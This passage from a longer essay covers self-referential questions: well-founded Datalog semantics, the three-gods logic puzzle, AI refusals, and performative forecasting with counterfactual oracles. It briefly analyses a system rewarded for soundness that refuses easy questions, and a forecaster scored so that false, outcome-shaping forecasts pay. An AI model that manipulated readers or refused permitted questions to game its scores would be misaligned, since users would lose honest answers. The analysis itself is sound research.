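The proof translates machines into rules. Each machine has a few registers that hold whole numbers. It can add one to a register, subtract one, or set it to an arbitrarily chosen whole number. Each state of the machine has a fact that depends, through a "not", on the facts for the possible next states. An endless chain of facts therefore corresponds to an endless run of the machine. The rules pass the test exactly when the machine halts for every starting number and every choice of numbers along the way. Confirming this requires ruling out every infinite sequence of choices.

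### Returning "undefined"

In 1988 Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf proposed an alternative to screening, the well-founded semantics. It accepts every program and labels each fact true, false or undefined. The system can compute these labels by keeping a low estimate that includes only facts that are certainly true and a high estimate that includes all facts that may be true.

1. Start with an empty low estimate.
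2. Derive everything that follows if "not" holds for each fact outside the low estimate. The result is the high estimate.
3. Derive everything that follows if "not" holds only for facts outside the high estimate. The result is the new low estimate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until neither estimate changes.

Facts in the final low estimate are true, facts outside the final high estimate are false, and the rest are undefined.

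On the third board, the first high estimate contains *a* and *b*, since both have a move and no position is yet certainly won. Only *c* is outside it, and *b* has a move to *c*, so the new low estimate contains *b*. Now that *b* is certainly won, *a* has no move to a position that might be lost, so it drops out of the high estimate. Both estimates then contain just *b*, so *b* is won and *a* and *c* are lost.

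On the second board, the high estimate again contains *a* and *b*. Each position's only move leads to a position in that estimate, so the low estimate stays empty and nothing changes. Both positions are undefined, which correctly marks them as drawn. *First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) states that, under this semantics, the one-line rule solves every finite game.

The method resembles Kripke's construction but treats claims supported only by each other as false. The rule "*p* if *p*" makes *p* false, whereas Kripke leaves "This sentence is true" without a value. Databases need this stricter treatment. Suppose the only flights run from Oslo to Rome and back. The rules say that Oslo reaches Lima if Rome does, and that Rome reaches Lima if Oslo does. Neither city reaches Lima, so the database should treat both claims as false.

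On a stratified program, the well-founded semantics never returns "undefined" and always agrees with the layer-by-layer method. A designer who replaces the check with this semantics therefore keeps every answer and also gets the ones the check would have blocked.

An undefined answer can occur even when no data is missing. In *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation*, Thapa (2026) gives the example of a policy that approves an eligible application unless it is blocked. A high-risk application is blocked unless it is cleared, and an audited one is cleared unless it is blocked. If an application is eligible, high-risk and audited, and the database holds nothing else about it, then "blocked" and "cleared" each depend on the other being false. Both are undefined, and so is the approval. Adding a separate clearance or deleting the high-risk label makes the approval true,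 while recording a violation or deleting the audit makes it false.

Thapa mainly asks how few such changes would resolve an undefined answer. Deciding whether a given number of changes is enough is NP-complete, even for the one-line game, so no known method is fast on every large case. Detecting an undefined answer can therefore be much easier than finding the fewest changes that would resolve it.

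*Negation in Datalog* notes that it is undecidable whether a program could ever return "undefined", because a program could avoid it on every database tried so far and still return it on a larger one. A designer can nevertheless eliminate undefined answers. Flum, Kubierschky and Ludäscher, in *Total and Partial Well-Founded Datalog Coincide*, proved that every program can be rewritten to derive the same true facts and never return "undefined". The rewritten program's only recursive rule is the rule of the game. Facts that were undefined become false, which suits the question "Can the player to move force a win?", since the answer in a drawn position is no. It suits the approval policy less well, because the applicant would receive a refusal that hides a conflict in the rules.

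### Why the method always finishes

A Datalog system can always work out which facts are undefined, without anyone having to recognise a paradox beforehand. The database names finitely many things and the program uses finitely many relations, so there are only finitely many possible facts. The system only adds facts to the low estimate and only removes them from the high one, so each estimate can change at most as many times as there are possible facts. Once both stop changing, the facts in the high estimate but not the low one are undefined. For a fixed program, the calculation takes polynomial time in the size of the database.

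Adding a symbol like *s* removes this guarantee, because the rules can then generate infinitely many facts and even one round may never finish. Such a language can also describe the run of any program, using *s* to count the steps. Let "halted" be the fact that some machine *M* eventually halts, and add the rule:

```
star if halted and not star
```

If *M* halts, the rule amounts to "star if not star", so "star" is undefined. If *M* never halts, "star" is false. A system that always computed the right value could determine whether any given machine halts, which Turing proved impossible.

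Banning circular definitions does not restore the guarantee. The rule "endless if not halted" passes the ordinary check, and "endless" is definitely true or false for each *M*, but no program can compute which for every *M*. Apt and Blair (1990) showed in *Arithmetic Classification of Perfect Models of Stratified Programs* that, with such symbols, stratified programs can define sets arbitrarily high in the arithmetic hierarchy, a scale of increasingly hard problems that starts with the computable ones. Blair, Marek and Schlipf proved in *The Expressiveness of Locally Stratified Programs* that locally stratified programs go further still. The check gives every fact a definite truth value, but a program is guaranteed to find that value only if the language is limited. Datalog, like Presburger arithmetic, is decidable because of what its language leaves out.

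Datalog also leaves out any way for a rule to refer to the value "undefined". If *p* is undefined, "not *p*" is undefined too, so no rule can treat the missing answer as a fact and react to it. Suppose a designer added a test for undefined facts and someone wrote these two rules:

```
p if not p
p if undefined(p)
```

If *p* is true, neither rule supports it. If *p* is false, the first rule makes it true, and if *p* is undefined, the second does. None of the three values is stable, so the system would need a fourth.

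## A logic puzzle in which silence is a third answer

A Datalog rule cannot mention the value "undefined", but people who question a system can see when it refuses to answer, and they can ask about that too. A puzzle that the logician George Boolos published in 1996 as "The Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever" shows how much they can learn from a refusal. Boolos credited Raymond Smullyan with the idea and the computer scientist John McCarthy with an extra complication. Three gods, A, B and C, are named True, False and Random in some order. True always tells the truth, False always lies, and Random does one or the other by chance. The task is to find out which god is which by asking three yes-or-no questions, each put to one god. McCarthy's complication is that the gods understand English but answer "da" or "ja", and the questioner doesn't know which word means yes and which means no.

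*A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008) handles both the lying and the unknown words by putting one question inside another. Instead of "Is A Random?", the questioner asks, "If I asked you whether A is Random, would you say ja?" True and False both reply "ja" if A is Random and "da" if he is not. Suppose A is Random and "ja" means yes. True would say "ja" to the plain question, so he replies "ja". False would say "da" to the plain question, but he lies about that and also replies "ja". If "ja" means no, the meanings of the question and the reply are both reversed, so the gods still give the same replies.

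The questioner first asks B this question. If B says "ja", either B or A is Random, so C is not Random. If B says "da", A is not Random. The questioner then asks the god who is not Random two more questions of the same form, "Are you True?" and "Is B Random?", and the answers identify all three gods.

### Questions that a god cannot answer

The puzzle allows any yes-or-no question, so Rabern and Rabern tried asking a god whether he will answer with his word for *no*. True cannot reply truthfully, and they conclude that his head explodes because he is infallible. False is unharmed because either word would be a lie. If the question is whether he will answer with his word for *yes*, True can give either reply, but False cannot answer because both replies would be true.

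Random can reply to both questions, at least in the version that Rabern and Rabern prefer, where a coin toss determines which word he uses. In Boolos's version the coin determines whether Random tells the truth or lies, so his answers can be predictable. If asked, "Are you going to answer this question with a lie?", he has to say no however the coin falls. In Rabern and Rabern's version, two questions are enough to identify any one god. A god whose head explodes at the first question is True, one whose head explodes at the second is False, and one who survives both is Random.

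A more elaborate question can reveal more. Rabern and Rabern illustrate this with an easier puzzle, in which the gods Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus all tell the truth in English. The questioner asks A whether at least one of these is true: B is Eurus, or B is Zephyr and A will answer no to this very question.

| B's name | What the question amounts to | A's response |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus | Something true whatever A replies | Yes |
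| Aeolus | Something false whatever A replies | No |
| Zephyr | "Will you answer no to this question?" | His head explodes |

The question about life on Europa has the same structure, except that the refusal there revealed a fact by accident, while here the questioner designs the question so that a refusal will reveal one. Rabern and Rabern then identify the other two gods with one more question, which they put to B because A's head may have exploded. They also found a version of the question that solves Boolos's original puzzle in two steps.

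### Counting the outcomes

There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to match three names to three gods. Two yes-or-no questions have only 2 × 2 = 4 possible outcomes, too few to tell the six arrangements apart. If silence counts as a third answer, two questions have 3 × 3 = 9 possible outcomes, which may be enough.

The count of nine applies only if the questioner can recognise the third response. An exploding head is easy to recognise, but the questioner could not distinguish a god who went on thinking forever from one who was slow to answer.

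Gabriel Uzquiano (2010) let the gods stay silent instead of exploding, and solved Rabern and Rabern's version of the puzzle in two questions. His gods may be silent because they lack knowledge. If Random's coin has not yet landed, True cannot truthfully state what Random would say, and False cannot be sure of lying about it. If True and False can predict how the coin will land, the questioner can instead ask a paradoxical question, L: "If I asked whether you will answer da to L, would you say ja?" True and False would each have to say "ja" if and only if they said "da", so neither can reply, but Random can.

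Wheeler and Barahona, in *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved in less than three questions*, use a question that relies on lack of knowledge. They ask A whether he and B would agree on whether Lisbon is south of Oxford. The table gives A's possible responses in English. (A nested wording again takes care of "da" and "ja".)

| A, B, C | If Random always replies | If Random may stay silent |
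|---|---|---|
| True, False, Random | No | No |
| False, True, Random | Yes | Yes |
| True, Random, False | Silence | Silence |
| False, Random, True | Silence | Silence |
| Random, True, False | Yes or no | Yes, no or silence |
| Random, False, True | Yes or no | Yes, no or silence |

Suppose Random always replies. A "yes" or "no" from A leaves three possible arrangements, and B is not Random in any of them. The questioner then asks B whether he and C would agree. B says no if he is True and C is False, says yes if he is False and C is True, and stays silent if C is Random. If A was silent, B is Random, and the questioner only has to find out whether A lies by asking him directly whether Lisbon is south of Oxford.

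### When Random may also stay silent

Uzquiano then proposed a harder puzzle, in which Random says "da", says "ja" or stays silent with equal probability. Wheeler and Barahona proved that no method is certain to solve it in two questions, even though two questions have nine possible outcomes and there are only six arrangements of the gods. Whichever god receives the first question may be Random. If he is, his response reveals nothing about the order of the other two, so two arrangements remain possible after every response. The other four arrangements can produce only three different responses, so at least two of them must produce the same one. After that response, at least four arrangements remain possible, and a second question can distinguish only three.

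Despite the paper's title, this proof does not affect the two-question solutions to the earlier puzzles, because it depends on Random being able to stay silent, so that his silence looks the same as anyone else's.

The proof is also about solving the puzzle with certainty. With Wheeler and Barahona's questions, a third question is needed only if B is Random, so two are enough in two-thirds of cases. A is certain to be silent if B is Random, and has a one-in-three chance of being silent if A is Random. If all six arrangements were equally likely beforehand, A's silence therefore makes the odds three to one that B is Random.

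### Whether the gods have to reply

The two-question solutions face a more basic objection. Boolos wrote that the gods "will answer all questions in their own language". Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga (2018), in *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in Its Purest Form*, take this to mean that a god always replies. They call a question admissible for a god if he will answer it with "da" or "ja", and they allow only admissible questions. Every question then has two possible responses, and the puzzle takes three questions.

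This is a fair reading of Boolos, although the sentence may only be about which language the gods use. But True cannot keep a promise to answer every yes-or-no question, so someone has to screen out the inadmissible ones. Suppose a referee does this for the truthful gods in the easier puzzle. The elaborate question is inadmissible for A only if B is Zephyr. If the referee rejected it in exactly that case, the questioner would learn that B is Zephyr, just as they would from the exploding head. To avoid revealing this, the referee would have to reject the question whatever B's name is, even when A could have answered it.

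A refusal that depends on the facts therefore carries information about them, even though abstaining asserts nothing. *Assertoric Semantics and the Computational Power of Self-Referential Truth* (2012) generalises the point by showing that an agent who can use sentences like "This sentence is false" can more efficiently solve certain problems that require finding things out by asking questions. Most philosophers have agreed that such sentences are useless, though they disagree about whether they mean anything.

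### Questions about abstaining

The questioner used the gods' silence to learn about something else, but a questioner can also ask a system directly about its own silence. Here are two such questions, alongside the one that opened the discussion.

| Question | *f*(yes) | *f*(no) | *f*(abstain) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will you abstain on this question?" | no | no | yes | no |
| "Will you answer no to this question?" | no | yes | no | none |
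| "Will you answer no or abstain?" | no | yes | yes | none |

The system can safely answer "no" to the first question, because by answering it has not abstained. An overcautious screen that blocked this question would make "yes" the correct answer and prevent the system from giving an answer that would have been correct.

The last question is paradoxical. If the system answers yes, it has neither answered no nor abstained, so it is wrong. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because it has done one of the two things it denied doing. If it abstains, it makes no error, but "yes" becomes the correct answer, as it does for the arithmetical sentence *D*.

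### The strengthened liar

Philosophers met the same difficulty in the theory of truth. One remedy for "This sentence is false" is to let some sentences be neither true nor false, which is the counterpart of abstaining. The "strengthened liar" is built to defeat that remedy: "This sentence is not true." If it is neither true nor false, it is not true. But that is what it states, so it seems to be true.

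Philosophers call this pattern "revenge". Whatever category a theory creates for paradoxical sentences, someone can write a new sentence that mentions it. *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) accepts that a meaningful sentence may lack a definite truth value. It proposes keeping track of which sentences are meaningful. The principle that a sentence is true exactly when what it states is the case would then apply only to those sentences. This resembles a screen, and an obvious candidate for revenge is "This sentence is not both meaningful and true".

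A theory can avoid revenge paradoxes by leaving the third category out of the language it describes, as Kripke's does. The designer of a question-answering system can do this only by limiting questions to a restricted language such as Datalog, because ordinary English already has a word for refusing.

They can also ask about a refusal after it has happened. Suppose that "The sentence on line 1 is not true" appears on both line 1 and line 2 of a page. Gaifman (1992) assigns truth values to each written sentence separately, even if the words are the same. The one on line 1 gets no truth value, and the one on line 2 is true. Similarly, a system that abstained on "Will you answer no or abstain?" can correctly answer yes to "Did you answer no or abstain last time?" because the new answer cannot change the earlier refusal.

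### Explaining a refusal

Abstaining asserts nothing, so it can never be false, and this is enough to keep a question-answering system sound. A theory of truth cannot abstain in the same way, because it is supposed to state what status each sentence has.

But a system that explains its refusals makes statements too. A natural explanation is "This question has no correct answer". If the system refuses "Will you answer no or abstain?", this explanation is false, because refusing makes "yes" correct. The same explanation is false if the system refuses "Will you answer no to this question?", because refusing makes "no" correct.

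The explanation suits a different kind of question, such as one the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Grelling. A word is heterological if it is not true of itself. "German" is heterological, because it is not a German word. Is "heterological" heterological? Both "yes" and "no" lead to a contradiction. The contradiction does not depend on who replies, so a refusal does not make either answer correct.

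For questions about the system's own output, a better explanation is "Either definite answer from me would be wrong". It describes the values of *f* at yes and at no, which don't depend on what the system actually does. It remains true even for a revenge question that refers to the explanation itself, such as "Will you answer no, or refuse with that explanation?", because both definite answers would be wrong. Refusing with the explanation makes "yes" the correct answer, but this is consistent with the explanation, which doesn't imply that no correct answer exists.

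The system can safely give this explanation only if it has worked out the reaction function, and no screen can do that in every case. If it refused because it ran out of time, it should give that reason instead.

An explanation can also turn an abstention into an answer. Suppose the system abstains on "Will you answer no or abstain?" and adds, "The correct answer is yes, but I can't give it." If only the official output counts as an answer, the remark is true. If the remark counts as answering yes, it is false, because the system has neither answered no nor abstained. So the designer has to decide what counts as an abstention before questions about abstaining have definite answers.

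### Asking about a different question

A questioner can also ask whether the system will refuse another question. Suppose question 6 is "Will you abstain on question 7?" If question 7 is already written down and does not depend on the answer to question 6, the system can run its screen on question 7. If the screen rejects question 7, the system can answer yes to question 6. If the screen lets it through, the system also has to predict whether it will find an answer to question 7 before its time runs out, and often it can only do this by working on question 7 first.

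Prediction fails if the questioner chooses question 7 after hearing the answer to question 6. Suppose the questioner follows this plan:

- If the answer is yes, question 7 will be "Is seven prime?"
- If the answer is no, question 7 will be "Will you answer no to this question?"

If the system answers no to question 6, it must either abstain on question 7, which makes its "no" wrong, or give a wrong answer to question 7. If it answers yes, it can easily answer question 7, but doing so makes its "yes" wrong, so it can stay sound only by refusing to say whether seven is prime. Rewarding soundness alone would therefore give the system a reason to refuse easy questions so that its earlier predictions come true.

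The designer could avoid this by having the system refuse every question about its refusals. Such a rule reveals nothing about question 7, but people will soon notice it, and then anyone except the system can say what it will do with the next question of this kind. The rule also blocks trivial questions, such as whether the system will abstain on "Is nine prime?" An exception for the easy cases would make refusals informative again, because if the system answered whenever the truth was "no, I won't abstain" and refused otherwise, each refusal would mean yes.

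Even a strict rule of silence may not hide much. Anyone can usually find out whether the system will refuse question 7 by asking question 7. Wheeler and Barahona also imagine gods with a code of "omertà", who stay silent if anyone asks directly about a god's identity. The questioner can get round the code by asking A whether B will always answer differently from A on whether Lisbon is south of Oxford. The questioner can identify all the gods with three questions of this sort, none of which is self-referential or directly about a god's identity.

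### Random and unexplained refusals

The designer could make refusals harder to interpret by having the system refuse some harmless questions at random. Take "Is there life on Europa, or will you answer no to this question?" Suppose the system knows whether there is life on Europa, and the questioner thinks both possibilities equally likely. If the system refuses only when the question is paradoxical, a refusal means that Europa is lifeless. If the system also refuses a fraction *r* of the time when there is life, the probability that Europa is lifeless, given a refusal, is

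1 / (1 + *r*).

Refusing 20% of the time when there is life only lowers this probability from 100% to 83%, and refusing half the time lowers it to 67%. The system would have to refuse the question every time to bring it back to 50%, where a refusal gives no information.

Repetition weakens the disguise further. If the system makes a new random choice each time, the chance that it refuses the harmless version ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024 when *r* is one half. To prevent this, the system has to remember its decision and apply it to every rewording of the question, but it may be unable to recognise the rewordings.

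Wheeler and Barahona's last puzzle replaces False with a god called Devious, who lies if he is certain he can and otherwise behaves like Random, saying "da", "ja" or nothing by chance. This disguises him more thoroughly, since no question is sure to silence him. An honest system that copied this policy would have to guess whenever it could not be certain of answering correctly, so it would no longer be sound. Even with Devious in the puzzle, three well-chosen questions still identify all three gods.

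A simpler policy is to give the same unexplained output for every refusal, which the symbol "noprediction" would allow in the Scientist AI design. The questioner then can't tell directly whether the system lacked information, ran out of time or detected a paradox. But the questioner can build the question around a fact that the system certainly has and can look up quickly, so that a paradox is the most likely reason for a refusal.

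Ordinary users lose more from this policy, because they can use the reason for a refusal to decide what to do next. If the system ran out of time, they can give it longer, and if it lacked a fact, they may be able to supply it. More time or facts won't help with a paradoxical question, but they could ask a second system, or ask the first one afterwards what it did.

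## Forecasts that change what they predict

The self-referential questions discussed so far mostly come from people trying to trick a system, but people also ask them in good faith. Suppose a campaign manager asks how likely a candidate is to win and plans to publish the answer. If voters respond to forecasts, the question is self-referential because the answer can affect the result. Many such questions have correct answers, and a system that refused them all would be a poor forecaster.

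### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that the tools of economics and statistics could not forecast the economy, because people act on a forecast published with authority and their actions change the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). The philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", and for a time he thought it set the social sciences apart from the natural sciences.

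A forecast can make itself more or less likely to come true. When a website predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there and the road fills.

Two papers replied to the sceptics in 1954. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, in which voters may join the likely winner or rally to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about prices. All three asked when a public prediction can still come true after people react to it, that is, when the reaction function *f* has a fixed point. They showed that *f* has one if the possible outcomes have fixed limits and *f* is continuous, so that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

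The proofs use a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, but a forecast of a single probability needs only its simplest case. Suppose *f* is continuous and turns every forecast from 0 to 1 into a chance from 0 to 1. The gap *f*(*p*) − *p* cannot be negative at *p* = 0, because no chance is below 0, and it cannot be positive at *p* = 1, because no chance is above 1. Since the gap is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere between or at these endpoints, and there *f*(*p*) = *p*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's version as a drawing exercise. Nobody can draw a line from the left side of a square to the right side without touching the diagonal, lifting the pencil, or leaving the square.

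*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) reports that Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction, in which nobody else hears the forecast. This was too optimistic. Palacio-Vera points out that to find the fixed point, a forecaster has to know *f*, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on only a very narrow class of data.

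### An election

Suppose a candidate has a 0.5 chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, and a published forecast of *p* changes the chance to 0.3 + 0.5*p*. If the system announces 0.5, the chance becomes 0.55, so the forecast is wrong. If it announces 0.6, the chance becomes 0.6, so the forecast is correct.

The system can't stay neutral by refusing to answer, because a refusal would leave the candidate with a 0.5 chance of winning instead of 0.6, which helps the rival.

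A forecast can be correct even if publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely. If voters rally to the underdog, a published forecast of *p* might change a candidate's chance of winning to 0.9 − 0.5*p*. Raising the forecast then lowers the candidate's chance, but a forecast of 0.6 is still correct because it results in a chance of 0.6.

The forecaster could solve an equation to find 0.6, or start with 0.5 and keep replacing the forecast with the chance it produces. Under the first rule this gives 0.5, 0.55, 0.575, 0.5875 and so on, and the distance to 0.6 halves each time. Engineers do something similar when they retrain a model on data that its own predictions have influenced. Machine learning researchers have studied such effects since 2020 under the name "performative prediction". A theorem in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey implies that, for forecasts like these scored by squared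 error, repeated retraining converges if changing the forecast always changes the chance by a smaller amount.

If people react more strongly, retraining can fail to reach a correct forecast. Suppose the chance of victory is 1.1 − 1.2*p*, cut off at 0 and 1, where *p* is the forecast. The correct forecast is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.6 and retrains after each result gets 0.38, then 0.644, then about 0.33. The swings keep growing until the forecasts alternate between certain defeat and certain victory.

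A forecaster can also misjudge how strongly people will react. If voters react half as strongly as expected, the chance after a forecast of *p* is 0.4 + 0.25*p*. A forecast of 0.6 then leads to a chance of only 0.55, and the correct forecast is about 0.53.

### Rewarding accuracy

A correct forecast need not be the one that earns the best score. Suppose the designer penalises the system by the squared difference between its forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. This is a standard way to encourage honest probabilities when forecasts don't affect outcomes. If the chance of winning is *f*, the average penalty is

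*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = *f* − 2*fp* + *p*².

Substituting *f* = 0.3 + 0.5*p* reduces this to 0.3 − 0.1*p*. The correct forecast, 0.6, has an average penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 1, which says the candidate is certain to win, has an average penalty of 0.2, even though the candidate's chance of winning is then 0.8. The false forecast scores better because it makes the result more predictable.

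Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a forecast "performatively stable" if no other forecast would score better on the outcomes that the original forecast causes. Here 0.6 is stable, because 0.6 is the best forecast for a candidate with a 0.6 chance. A forecast is "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest penalty when each forecast is scored on the outcomes it causes. Here the optimal forecast is 1. A screen for paradox would rightly let this question through, but the scoring rule would still reward a wrong answer.

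*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses training procedures that avoid this reward. These procedures hold the outcome fixed while choosing the best forecast of it, then update the outcome and repeat. If the forecast stops changing, it is honest. When several honest forecasts exist, the starting point determines which one the system reaches, so the system doesn't select the one that best serves some goal.

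### When the reaction jumps

Now suppose a supporter pays for a last round of advertising if the forecast is below 0.5. Otherwise, the supporter does nothing and the candidate's volunteers stay at home. The candidate's chance of winning becomes 0.7 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0.2 after any other forecast.

| Output | Chance under the gradual rule | Chance under the jump rule |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
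| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.2 |

No single forecast is correct under the jump rule. A forecast can only result in 0.7 or 0.2, but announcing 0.7 produces 0.2 and announcing 0.2 produces 0.7. The question is therefore paradoxical for a system that must answer with one number.

Such thresholds are common where people use forecasts to make decisions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who pay extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed value.

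If the jump is replaced with a steep slope, a correct forecast exists again, but this may not help much in practice. Suppose the chance falls steadily from 70% to 20% as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%. The correct forecast is then about 49.8%. If the system rounds it to 50%, the chance becomes 45%, so rounding by a fifth of a percentage point makes the forecast wrong by five points.

Perdomo shows that a randomised forecast can be right on average even if the reaction jumps. Under the jump rule, the system could announce 0.499 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The candidate's chance of winning is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the average forecast is 0.4994. By moving the first number closer to 0.5, the system can make the difference between the average forecast and the chance of winning as small as it likes.

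Anyone who kept separate records for the two forecasts would see that candidates won 70% of the time after one and 20% after the other. Perdomo's guarantee covers only checks that treat nearly identical forecasts in nearly the same way. By the standard of soundness used for other questions, both forecasts are wrong.

His result has a practical advantage over the 1954 theorems because the forecaster doesn't need to know the reaction function. A suitable learning method makes a forecast for each of *n* cases and adjusts after each outcome. For later cases, the system randomly picks one of the *n* forecasting rules it used along the way. The remaining average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. This could work for a school system that makes thousands of similar forecasts, but not for an election, which happens only once.

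Forecasts that are right on average can also be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, the event's chance is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise. Mixing two forecasts close to 0.5 is right on average but has an average squared error of about 0.25, and no single forecast does worse. Announcing 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of only 0.01, because it makes the result nearly certain.

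### Answering for a world in which nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the loop without refusing the question. Their counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, and they propose a way to train it.

1. The oracle produces a forecast *o* of some quantity *F*, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, a random device erases the forecast before anyone reads it.
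3. If the device erases the forecast, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy, for example with −(*F* − *o*)².
4. If the device leaves the forecast alone, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.

The oracle can affect its reward only when the device erases its forecast, so its best choice is the average value of *F* in those cases. That average doesn't depend on *o*, because nobody reads *o* when it is erased. The new question therefore has a constant reaction function and one correct answer. That answer is 0.5 under both election rules if people react to an erasure as they would to having no forecast. The design also removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers.

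The experiment with 26 fictional companies trained a network this way. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on the forecasts people read. The network had learned to predict what a company would earn if nobody read the forecast, which differs from what the company will earn when people do read it.

The automated system can reward the oracle properly only if it can establish what happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, where the answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that training could be slow and expensive. If the device erased 1% of forecasts for an election held every four years, the oracle would get one scored example about every 400 years, so it would have to learn mostly from other questions.

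An erasure also leaves people without the answer they wanted, so they may ask again in different words. If they do, the oracle trains on an outcome that its answer to the reworded question has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle an erased question for the same reason.

The loop can return even if nobody repeats a question. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's. In the election with the gradual rule, suppose voters react to whichever forecast remains when the other is missing. Each oracle should then answer 0.3 plus 0.5 times the other's forecast, so the only consistent result is for both to answer 0.6, the fixed point the design was meant to avoid. Under the jump rule, one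 could answer 0.7 and the other 0.2, each correct for a world in which people read only the other forecast.

Heitzig objects to the counterfactual question itself, which asks what would happen if nobody read the answer. Someone who reads the answer is never in that situation, and knew this when asking. When the campaign manager publishes 0.5, the candidate's actual chance is 0.55.

This objection concerns the usefulness of the answer. A forecast labelled "if nobody reads this" can still be correct. A manager also needs it to measure the effect of publishing the correct public forecast, which raises the candidate's chance from 0.5 to 0.6. If an outcome doesn't depend on what readers believe, as with tomorrow's weather, the two questions have the same answer. But someone who wants to know what will happen after an influential forecast comes out needs a different oracle.

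### Answering with a set

Heitzig still asks about the world in which people read the answer, but lets the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of one. The oracle then doesn't have to choose among the three self-fulfilling forecasts for the founder's start-up, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

Let *f*(*C*) be the chance that results if the oracle announces the set *C*. Requiring *f*(*C*) to belong to *C* is too weak, because the set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always satisfies this requirement. Asking for the smallest such set doesn't work either. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both satisfy the requirement, and neither contains the other, so the oracle would again have to choose between them.

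Heitzig's stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Someone who hears "between 0.5 and 0.6" may decide to act as if the oracle had said 0.55. A set *C* is strongly self-consistent if

*C* = { *f*(*C′*) : *C′* ⊆ *C* },

which means that *C* contains exactly the chances that can result when people adopt some part of *C* as the answer. No way of narrowing the answer can make it false, and every number in it can come about in some such way.

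The subsets of *C* include the empty set, ∅, which stands for a refusal. Every strongly self-consistent set must therefore contain *f*(∅), which is 0.5 in the election.

A smallest strongly self-consistent set always exists. Let *F*(*C*) be the set of all chances that result from parts of *C*. Enlarging *C* only adds parts, so it never removes anything from *F*(*C*). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any such operation has a least fixed point, which here is the smallest set *C* with *F*(*C*) = *C*.

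1. Collect every set *C* for which *F*(*C*) lies inside *C*. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 is one of them. Let *L* be what they have in common.
2. *L* lies inside each of these sets, so *F*(*L*) lies inside each of them too, and therefore inside *L*.
3. Applying *F* once more shows that *F*(*F*(*L*)) lies inside *F*(*L*). So *F*(*L*) is one of the collected sets and contains *L*. Since each contains the other, *F*(*L*) = *L*.

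Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this one doesn't require a continuous reaction, so it also covers the jump.

To apply it to the election, we have to say how voters react to a set. In one of his examples, Heitzig supposes that people react to the highest number in the set, as voters might if the campaign quoted only that number. Under the gradual rule, *f*(*C*) is 0.3 plus half the highest number in *C*, and *f*(∅) is 0.5. We can build the smallest set by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding *f*(*C*) to *C*.

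- The empty set leads to 0.5.
- The set {0.5} leads to 0.55.
- The set {0.5, 0.55} leads to 0.575, and so on.

These numbers approach 0.6 without reaching it. But someone who adopted the whole infinite list would react to its upper limit, 0.6, and make 0.6 the result, so 0.6 belongs in the set too. The smallest strongly self-consistent set is therefore 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, together with 0.6.

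An endless list of isolated numbers is an awkward forecast, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may report only intervals. The answer is then "between 0.5 and 0.6". Heitzig proves that the interval always runs from the chance after a refusal to the fixed point that repeated forecasting reaches from there, if readers' reactions meet certain conditions. The reaction to single numbers must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises, and the reaction to a set must lie within the range of reactions to its members. Readers who react to the middle or the bottom of the interval also meet these conditions, so they get the same answer.

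The jump rule doesn't meet these conditions, but we can still calculate the answer. A refusal leads to 0.5, announcing 0.5 leads to 0.2, and announcing 0.2 leads to 0.7. Further announcements add no new values, so the smallest set is {0.2, 0.5, 0.7}, and the interval version runs from 0.2 to 0.7. If the oracle announces this interval and voters react to its top, the chance becomes 0.2, which is in the interval, so the interval is a correct answer even though no single number is.

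### How much a wide interval tells its reader

Under the gradual rule, the interval from 0.5 to 0.6 is less informative than the correct single forecast, 0.6, but it can still be right if the oracle has misjudged how strongly voters react. If they react half as strongly as expected, announcing 0.6 produces a chance of 0.55, so the single forecast is wrong but the interval is right. If they react twice as strongly as expected, however, the chance is 0.7, which is outside the interval.

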